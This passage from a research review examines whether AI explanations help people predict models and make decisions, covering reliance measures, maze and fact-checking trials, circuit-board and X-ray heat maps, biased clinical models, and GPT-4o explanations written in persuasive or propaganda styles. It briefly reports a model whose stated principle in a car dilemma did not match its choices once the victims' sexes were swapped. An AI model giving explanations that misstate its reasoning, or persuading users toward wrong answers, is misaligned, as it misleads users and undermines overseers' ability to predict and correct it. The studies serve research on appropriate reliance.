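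If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of the 30 missing points, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 points of accuracy. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

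Some explanations misled the predictors. For about 6% to 15% of the test cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved.

Stand-ins can also succeed without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of a classifier, such as one that sorted short biographies by profession. As in Hase and Bansal's trial, the classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a stand-in that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, stand-ins given only the task and the category names scored above 70%, so they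 must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

Adding explanations changed little, even when one was plainly better than another. One method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and another with "professor", but both got the same average score. Hiding the category names created a different problem, because an "explanation" then beat every real method merely by revealing that category 0 meant "surgeon".

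These shortcuts weaken Mayne and colleagues' result less. Their predictors answered the same question with and without the explanation, so a predictor that is good at the task scores higher both times and has less room to improve. The explanation was also about a different patient, so it could not simply give away the answer. Their study is good evidence that the explanations contain useful information about the models. It does not show that people can extract that information, and Hong and Roth's volunteers mostly did not.

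The kind of output matters too. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no answers to longer texts. Explanations helped users predict what a model would put in a news summary, but there was much room for improvement with medical suggestions. The researchers suspect that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. An explanation can show how a model selects what to include, but not every medical fact it will use next.

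### When predicting the model is the job

A home buyer cares about the price of the apartment and has no reason to care what a model predicts, but other people do need to predict the model's output. In an earlier version of their paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) mention field workers who have to apply a decision rule themselves. If the rule is the organisation's policy, their job is to reproduce its output, and the two-feature display would be the best of the four.

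An overseer of a language model also needs to know how it will behave in untried cases. The car dilemma may have no agreed right answer to score anyone against, but an overseer who reads that the model avoids active measures will expect it not to swerve. People searching for hidden flaws in a model also need to know how it will behave. A good test for them has to include plenty of cases where the model errs or does something unexpected, as Poché and colleagues recommend, because people can score well on the other cases just by knowing the right answer.

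The apartment study contains an example of this use. The researchers needed a case where the model made a large mistake, to test whether participants would catch it. They saw from the multipliers that the model would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, so they designed an apartment to exploit that flaw. They write that this would have been harder if the model's workings had been hidden.

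## Reviews and law-school questions: explanations beside an equally accurate AI

People who priced apartments with a model's help would have done better by copying its prices. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed the same problem in one study after another. Researchers would report that explanations had raised people's accuracy, but the AI alone would have done better still. Two of the studies on their list look like this:

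| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI and its explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |

In the first study, people alone did barely better than chance, and the AI's help raised their accuracy by more than 23 points. But a website trying to catch deceptive reviews could have gained another 12 points by using the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues argue that the goal should be complementary performance, where people and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Explanations might help by showing people when the AI is probably wrong. The earlier studies were a poor test of that, because when the AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their scores.

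### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and test items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI got 42 of 50 items right (84%) on each review task. On the LSAT task, it got 13 of 20 questions right (65%), compared with 67% for people in a pilot.

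The trials involved 1,626 crowdworkers, about 100 per condition. One group worked alone. Another, the baseline, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. This baseline is demanding but fair, since most models can produce a confidence score anyway.

Participants learned the right answer after each item. For reviews, they earned five cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95% right. Copying the AI would have earned neither bonus.

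The explanations for reviews highlighted the words that LIME identified as having most influenced the AI. The researchers tried three highlighting strategies. The simplest highlighted only words that supported the AI's answer. A second also highlighted, in another colour, words that supported the opposite answer. The "adaptive" strategy highlighted both kinds of words when the AI's confidence was below its median of about 89%, and only the supporting words otherwise. In each set of reviews, the AI's confidence was below that median for seven of its eight mistakes, so the adaptive strategy showed participants the opposing evidence for all but one of them.

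The researchers also wanted to know whether better explanations would help, so one of them picked out a short, convincing phrase for each side of every review. For the LSAT, they found no program that could write reasonable explanations, so they used a preparation book and cut its explanations to two sentences at most. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same tone. This meant that when the AI was wrong, participants could still read a competent argument for its answer.

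### A point lower with explanations

These are the results for beer reviews:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw highlights for the AI's answer | 88% |

People and the AI achieved complementary performance without explanations. The effect of adding explanations was about −1 point, which was not significant (p = 0.24). The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2.5 to +0.6 points, so the highlights are unlikely to have added even one point on these 50 reviews.

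None of the strategies significantly beat the confidence score on any of the three tasks, and the expert-chosen phrases did no better than LIME's highlights. Berger and colleagues linked explanations to better results where people also learned the correct answers, but here people learned them after every item and still gained nothing. They did like the expert versions. Among beer participants, 70% of those with adaptive expert explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. (The researchers released their data, which others have since reanalysed to estimate how much explanations could have added.)

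### Gains and losses that cancel

The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, apparently because the explanations made them more willing to agree with it in both cases.

A made-up example shows how this can leave the average unchanged. Suppose that without explanations, people answer correctly in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and 50% of the cases where it is wrong. With explanations they agree with it more, and the figures become 95% and 30%. The results for 100 cases then depend on how often the AI is right:

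| AI alone | People without explanations | People with explanations | Explanatory effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right | 54 + 20 = 74 | 57 + 12 = 69 | −5 points |
| 80 right | 72 + 10 = 82 | 76 + 6 = 82 | 0 |
| 90 right | 81 + 5 = 86 | 85.5 + 3 = 88.5 | +2.5 points |

In the middle row, explanations gain four cases and lose four. In the last row they seem to help, but the AI alone would have scored 90, which is the pattern Bansal and colleagues criticised in earlier work. People respond to explanations in exactly the same way in all three rows. A researcher who picks the test cases can therefore change the sign of the explanatory effect just by changing how many of the AI's mistakes to include. (Real people would probably trust the AI less if it were right only 60% of the time, which would soften the differences.)

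The evidence for the two separate effects is weaker than for the average, because the losses come from eight beer reviews and seven LSAT questions, and the researchers show them in a chart without testing their statistical significance. Still, Buçinca and colleagues' ingredient lists also made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of these mistakes obvious and learned to disregard the AI. In a sample of written comments, 30% of book participants reported mostly ignoring it, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. The AI made only eight mistakes on the book reviews, so one or two unusual reviews could have produced the exception.

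The AI's advice also helped least with book reviews, raising accuracy by 2.2% relative to people alone, compared with 20.1% for LSAT questions. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee complementary performance, because a person and an AI that make the same mistakes can't correct each other.

### What counts as over-reliance

The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. Suppose someone misreads a sarcastic review as positive, sees that the AI also calls it positive, and gives that answer. This measure counts that as over-reliance, even though the person would have made the same mistake alone.

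*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten studies used the simple one. Another ten counted only cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Under that definition, people rely too much if they drop a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and too little if they keep a wrong answer when the AI is right. The other two also classified cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful.

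The stricter definitions require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, which 20 of the 22 studies collected. Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's answer immediately, so they could not tell whether it had changed an individual's mind, though they could still compare randomly assigned groups that faced the same wrong answers. But asking people to answer first also changes how they decide. In the apartment experiments, the harm from showing the model's workings disappeared when people set their own prices first.

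Fok and Daniel Weld, two of the researchers behind the review trials, object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person should follow the AI, but on the rare occasion when it errs, following it counts as over-reliance under the usual definitions. Fok and Weld would instead ask who was more likely to be right, given what the person knew at the time. They think it is better still to measure how accurate the final decisions are.

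### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld mainly argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, though finding the path might have taken several minutes. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm it at a glance.

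Highlighted words in a review don't let readers check the AI's answer without reading the rest. In one example, an AI highlights a film review's praise for the special effects and calls the review positive, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but they don't show that it is wrong. Few of Bansal's participants seem to have used explanations for checking. Among those who had explanations and described their approach, about 5% mentioned using them to validate the AI's reasoning.

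When checking is easy, even a poor AI can help. Suppose an AI picks the right one of 1,000 image categories only 10% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell whether the AI is right, they accept its correct answers and solve the rest themselves:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier research. They judge that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the team either didn't achieve this or achieved it without needing the explanations. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known. A more convincing test would vary how easy an explanation is to check and predict the effect in advance.

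### Mazes with four exits

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran tests of this kind in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the risk of being wrong, and that many will just accept the answer if checking it takes about as much work as doing the task. They think this is why explanations failed in Bansal's trials, since reviews are easy to judge without help and the LSAT arguments were hard to follow.

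Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. For the group given explanations, it also drew its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although the researchers had predicted a benefit at 25 by 25. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced over-reliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy.

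In the second study, the AI described the same path in words ("left, up, right"). People accepted more wrong answers than when they saw the path drawn, and about as many as when they had no explanation. The two versions contained the same information, so this is good evidence that the effort of checking affects how many wrong answers people accept.

A third, exploratory study made the mistakes more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. The explanation is also unrealistic, because there would be no reason for a system that could detect the illegal step to recommend the exit. Mazes are a favourable case in general, because a line drawn through the maze can prove the recommendation correct, which nobody can do with a patient's scan or a loan application.

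### Links and documents

Questions of fact are closer to what people ordinarily ask language models, and people can check many of the answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The language model's answers were wrong half the time by design and came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

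| Added to the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 23% | 52% |

The explanations produced the same pattern of gains and losses as in Bansal's study, while the sources helped whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit. This fits the argument about verification, although people opened a source only about a quarter of the time. The low scores in the middle column exaggerate over-reliance, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Many participants would have given the AI's wrong answer without any advice.

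In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research, and all of them could open, on the same screen, the two documents behind the verdict. Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. But 83% of people without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of people with them. The explanations may have saved some effort, but some people evidently read them instead of the evidence. Participants also received a fixed payment, so choosing "more research" did not reduce their pay.

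### Paying people to think

Many studies pay participants in a way that gives them little reason to check anything. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of crowdworkers making decisions with AI, and 41 mentioned a basic payment but no bonus. In the fourth maze study, Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for each correct answer from one cent to 50 cents, and over-reliance fell. But low stakes cannot be the only reason explanations fail, because explanations also failed in Bansal's review trials, where people could earn the extra 50 cents or dollar only by doing better than the AI.

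Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe the choice with a formula. A person who wants the best return for their effort will accept the AI's answer if:

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ is the reward for a correct answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ is the cost of the effort. Suppose the reward is 6 pence, the penalty is 4 pence and the effort costs the equivalent of 1 penny. The last term is then 1/10, so someone with a 70% chance of being right would accept any AI answer with at least a 60% chance of being right. This over-reliance is a sensible response to the pay, and it shrinks as the stakes rise or the effort falls.

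To counteract it, Holstein and colleagues offered bonuses for independent work. Their 180 participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures, with an AI's answer and confidence on screen.

| Payment for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6p | 51% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it oneself when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% |

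The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer, but the one-point differences in accuracy could easily be chance. The paper reports these differences as highly significant, with t-statistics above 5. But they amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people per group the t-statistic should be around 0.5.

Some people also got around the scheme by choosing to solve the picture and then entering the AI's answer. In the group with a bonus on every picture, 45% of responses fit this pattern, compared with 17% in the group without bonuses. Some of the people who did this must simply have agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the money.

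### Telling people where the AI is weak

Another approach is to tell people which cases the AI tends to get wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases. One group saw the AI's overall accuracy and how often it had been right about similar individuals.

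| Help from the AI | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer, after learning that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Answer with confidence | 82.5% |
| Answer with accuracy on similar individuals | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without help, and their averages were slightly above the AI's 80%. But people told about the AI's strengths and weaknesses did no better than those shown a plain confidence score. Behzad and colleagues conclude that knowing the strengths and weaknesses helped people judge slightly better when to trust the AI, although the difference from the confidence group was not significant.

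They had also chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that half came with a high figure and half with a low one. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, people who saw either kind of figure were more likely to follow the AI on the four mistakes with high figures and less likely to follow it on the other four. A confidence score can therefore lead people to accept wrong answers, even though Bansal's explanations could not improve on it.

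## Heat maps for factory inspectors and doctors

Most of the people in these trials were crowdworkers or students, and few of their tasks resembled a real job. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on factory workers who inspect circuit boards and radiologists who read chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and some also saw a heat map, a saliency explanation that colours the areas of an image that influenced the score. In both jobs, people with heat maps did better than people with the score alone.

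### Two hundred circuit boards

The factory trial took place in 2021 at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. The researchers recruited all 56 available workers from one shift and included 48 in the analysis. Those 48 had worked there nearly 14 years on average. Each worker judged photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, and could compare every board with a picture of a faultless one.

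The AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. Of the 48 workers, 22 saw only the score and 26 also saw the heat map.

The AI had learned from 200 other photographs, all of faultless boards. It scored each new board by how closely the board resembled them, and the heat map showed the same comparison area by area. Areas that differed from a faultless board appeared in yellow or red, and normal areas in blue.

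A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time without finding any defects. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. On this measure, the same worker would score 50%.

| | Balanced accuracy | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score | 88.6% | 82.0% |
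| Workers with the score and heat map | 96.3% | 93.0% |
| AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% |

The heat map raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the share of defects found by 11 points (3.6 to 18.4). Both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heat map did not slow people down. Five of the six people excluded for running out of time were in the group without heat maps, which could have distorted the comparison. But Senoner and colleagues found a similar effect of 8.1 points when they included all 56 workers.

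### Where the improvement came from

The published averages imply roughly these numbers of mistakes per worker:

| | Defective boards approved (of 28) | Good boards rejected (of 172) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score | 5 | 8 |
| Workers with the score and heat map | 2 | 1 |
| AI alone | 2 | 3 |

Workers with only the score made more than twice as many mistakes as the AI and would have done better by copying it. Workers with the heat map performed about as well as the AI, and 19 of the 26 had a higher balanced accuracy. Their average advantage over the AI was small, about two good boards in 200.

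Most of the improvement came from workers accepting correct advice. The AI was right about 195 boards, and the heat map raised workers' agreement with it on these from 93.5% to 98.6%, a gain of about ten boards. The AI was wrong about only five boards, and the heat map raised the rate at which workers overruled it on these from 86.4% to 96.9%, a gain of about half a board.

Simply telling workers that the AI was right about 195 boards in 200 might therefore have achieved part of the effect, since they would probably have rejected its advice less often. But a general increase in agreement can't fully explain the effect, because workers with heat maps also overruled more of the AI's mistakes (P = 0.007). In Bansal's trials with beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw explanations seemed to overrule fewer of the AI's mistakes.

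### A pointer for people who know what to look for

A circuit board has many small parts, and a defect may affect only one of them. Without a heat map, a worker who sees a low score has to search the whole board, and may decide after a few seconds that the AI is mistaken. With a heat map, the worker can go straight to the bright patch and compare it with the picture of a faultless board. The worker can then see whether the patch marks a real defect, such as a missing component, or only dust, which Senoner and colleagues mention as a possible cause of AI errors.

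This is the kind of easy checking that Fok and Weld think explanations need to allow. It also fits Colin and colleagues' suggestion that saliency maps show people where to look but not what to look for. Experienced inspectors already know what a defect looks like, so the location may be all they need.

The researchers did not track where workers looked, so this account is an inference. The heat maps also didn't save time, as a shorter search might have. Perhaps workers without heat maps stopped searching after about five seconds whether or not they had found anything.

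Senoner and colleagues stress that the heat map contained no more information "from an AI perspective", because the score was identical in both groups. But the location of the suspected defect was new to the workers. An arrow pointing to the same place might have worked just as well, so the trial is better evidence for showing people where to look than for helping them understand the AI. The heat maps also stayed on screen throughout, so it is unknown whether the workers got better at inspecting without them.

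### The same boards without the experience

The researchers repeated the task with online workers who had no experience of inspecting boards, and added a group without any AI.

| Help from the AI | Balanced accuracy | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 53.6% |
| Score | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Score and heat map | 87.6% | 77.7% |

The heat map raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points (2.8 to 9.7), nearly as much as in the factory. People also overruled 79.1% of the AI's mistakes with the heat map, compared with 65.8% without it. Comparing a highlighted spot with a reference picture evidently takes little training.

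Unlike the factory workers, these people remained well below the AI's 95.6%, and would have done much better by following its score every time. They approved more than a fifth of the defective boards. Only half of the 861 people who began were in the final sample. Most of the others dropped out, failed the tutorial or ran out of time. Including many of those who had run out of time or marked nothing as defective barely changed the effect.

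### Fewer false alarms on chest X-rays

In the medical trial, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions, such as nodules, in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. Again, everyone saw a score, and 52 of the radiologists also saw a heat map. This one came from Grad-CAM, a common saliency method for neural networks.

| | Lesions found | X-rays without lesions cleared | Balanced accuracy |
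|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with the score | 90.4% | 68% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists with the score and heat map | 90.4% | 77% | 83.8% |
| AI alone | 71.4% | 93% | 82.2% |

The radiologists' figures in the middle column can be calculated from the other two. The heat map raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3), entirely by reducing false alarms. Precision, the share of X-rays called abnormal that had a lesion, rose by 6.4 points (P = 0.014). Both groups took between ten and eleven seconds per decision.

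Whether radiologists with heat maps beat the AI depends on how one weighs missed lesions against false alarms. Balanced accuracy puts the radiologists slightly ahead, because it gives an X-ray with a lesion about six times the weight of one without. If every X-ray counts equally, the AI is ahead, with 90% correct to the radiologists' 79% or so. Some extra weight is reasonable, since missing a lesion is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. But there were only seven lesions, so the ranking could easily have been different. If the AI had found one more, its balanced accuracy would have been 89%.

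The heat maps did not help radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Radiologists overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions with heat maps and 57.7% without them. That difference rests on five X-rays and could be chance, but it is the reverse of the difference found with circuit boards. Radiologists did accept more of the AI's correct predictions with heat maps (82.1%) than without them (72.4%).

Senoner and colleagues note, in explaining why they gave only the boards to non-experts, that faultless boards of one type all look the same, while healthy chests vary a great deal. A radiologist looking at the bright patch on an X-ray has no picture of how that patient's lung should look, and still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

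### Models that took old age for pneumonia

The US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI whose logic clinicians can review. One hope is that clinicians will notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, using deliberately biased models.

The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. In an online survey, they saw the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases without AI to establish a baseline and six with an AI's ratings for the three conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps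 with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

Some of the ratings came from reasonably accurate models and others from biased ones. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in elderly patients.

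Clinicians were right in 73% of their baseline judgements. The table shows how far accuracy moved from there, in percentage points:

| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings and heat maps | Difference made by heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.2 |

Heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps in both rows, so they did no harm by the definition of the explanatory effect. The ratings reduced accuracy, mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients did not have.

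The researchers had tried to make the faults easy to see. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models were "completely focused" on parts of the X-rays unrelated to the illness, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the models.

A heat map can highlight bone, but it does not show that the model is using bone density as a sign of age. The clinician has to realise that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, conclude that the rating is worthless, and diagnose the patient from the other evidence. Even a clinician who did all this perfectly would only be as accurate as they would have been without the AI.

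The survey also differed from hospital practice, and the participants were younger than average. Most did not specialize in reading images, so radiologists might have been quicker to see that the highlighted areas made no sense.

Senoner and colleagues suggest that the gain with sound models was only 1.5 points because participants also saw biased explanations and lost trust in the AI. That is possible, but distrust should also have made the clinicians harder to mislead, and those with heat maps still did nine points worse with the biased models.

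### Skin and brain images

Later clinical studies have also compared the AI's answer alone with the answer plus an explanation, and most of the effects are small. The largest clear gain comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations (P = 0.013). With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. According to the study's 2024 preprint, the gain was unrelated to the dermatologists' level of experience.

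The same dermatologists worked under both conditions, so practice may have contributed if the explanations came second. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), tested such a system, designed to give precisely located explanations in dermatologists' own terms. Clinicians' trust and confidence rose significantly, but their accuracy did not.

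The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several explanations in a randomised trial. They asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of each person's 12 images. Everyone saw its answer and confidence, and most also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI:

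| Added to the answer and confidence | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The heat map added less than a point to what the answer and confidence had achieved. The written explanation added about three, but it also led to the largest losses when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. If people kept responding the same way, the written explanation would be no better than the bare answer if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

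Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in each photograph. Only 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses were correct without the AI, and its help raised this by 21.5 points. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's article for MIT, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The group shown only the prediction did have the highest average, about eight points above the group with written explanations, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.268).

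Xu and colleagues also conclude that the doctors resisted wrong advice, because their accuracy hardly fell when the AI was mistaken. But the doctors got only about one diagnosis in nine right, so they had little accuracy to lose. Compared with the doctors, more of the 320 medical students who did the same task were correct only when the AI was. The researchers call such people deferential, although the description also fits someone who tried to overrule the AI but didn't know the right diagnosis.

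### Checking the board and checking the model

When factory workers looked at the component highlighted on a board, they were already inspecting it for defects, which was their task. But a clinician who looked at the bones highlighted by a biased model learned nothing about whether the patient had pneumonia. For clinicians, the heat map was useful only as evidence about the model, and they had little reason to know how such models go wrong.

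The results of the X-ray trials are more alike than their headline findings. Senoner's radiologists and Jabbour's clinicians both did somewhat better overall with heat maps, but the maps didn't clearly help people reject bad advice in either trial. With the circuit boards, by contrast, even beginners caught more of the AI's mistakes when they had a heat map, and everyone had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were judging.

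Other differences could also have contributed. The factory AI made occasional mistakes, while the biased models had a consistent fault. The factory's heat maps showed how a board differed from a normal one, which is easier to interpret than a map of what influenced a neural network. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving inspectors an AI with a consistent fault, such as one that treats a harmless change in a component's colour as a defect. If being able to check the highlighted spot is what matters, inspectors should still catch this AI's mistakes, but catch fewer without the reference picture.

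## Written explanations from language models

A written explanation can show people where to look, as a heat map does, and also give them a reason. Language models now attach written explanations to almost any answer. The circuit-fault trial tested these explanations as lessons that people read before working alone. In everyday use, people usually see the explanation while they are deciding, and several recent trials tested whether it improves their decisions.

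### Three ways to argue for a prediction

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 320 online workers one of two tasks. Half read a table of facts about an American and judged whether that person earned more than $108,000 a year. The other half judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a class. GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, supplied a prediction for each case. It was right about 72% to 76% of the time on incomes and 67% to 69% on students. Each worker judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

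A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written under one of three instructions: simply explain the prediction, explain it "using a persuasive style", or use a "propaganda and logical fallacies style". In one case, a 28-year-old executive worked only 28 hours a week. The neutral version states that this is less than full time but adds that executives often receive bonuses. The propaganda version describes her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" and presents her short week as a strategic choice.

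The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected persuasion to lower it. People followed the predictions more often with the neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The persuasive explanation produced a smaller increase that was not quite significant, and its propaganda seems to have put some people off. The persuasive explanation also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

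In an exploratory chart, Marusich and colleagues separate the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right. With explanations, people followed wrong predictions more often than without them, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. The researchers report no significance test for this comparison.

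Because GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, accuracy would still have risen by two points if people's agreement with its right and wrong answers had risen equally, by five points each. A trial with 80 people per version and 20 cases each would usually miss a gain of that size, so this one is only weak evidence against a small benefit, though it is good evidence against a large one.

The researchers also counted the people who were more accurate than the AI on their own set of cases:

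| Shown with the prediction | Beat the AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 of 80 |
| Neutral explanation | 25 of 80 |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 of 80 |
| Propaganda | 19 of 80 |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The count also treats a tie with the AI as a failure. Anyone who copied all of the AI's predictions would tie, so the count tends to penalise explanations that make people follow the AI.

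Newer models had appeared by the time the trial ended. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and automatic measures of tone and persuasiveness showed a similar pattern across the three styles. They did not test the newer texts on people.

### Judging a tutor's praise

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, report figures for both halves of this pattern. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which means crediting specific effort instead of just writing "good job". GPT-4 gave a verdict, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right 80% of the time. Everyone worked under every condition. These are averages over both groups:

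| Shown with the AI's verdict | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 29% | 72% |
| Written reasons | 86% | 23% | 74% |

Written reasons significantly changed how people responded to both right and wrong AI verdicts (p = 0.004 for each), but the overall gain was not significant. People took about 11 seconds per case with the reasons and six without them. They scored about 71% without any AI, and its help closed only a small part of the gap between their accuracy and GPT-4's.

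The trained tutors averaged 71% across all conditions, slightly below the online workers' 75%. They rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts but also more of its right ones, which lowered their average because the AI was right four times out of five.

### A paragraph or ten passages

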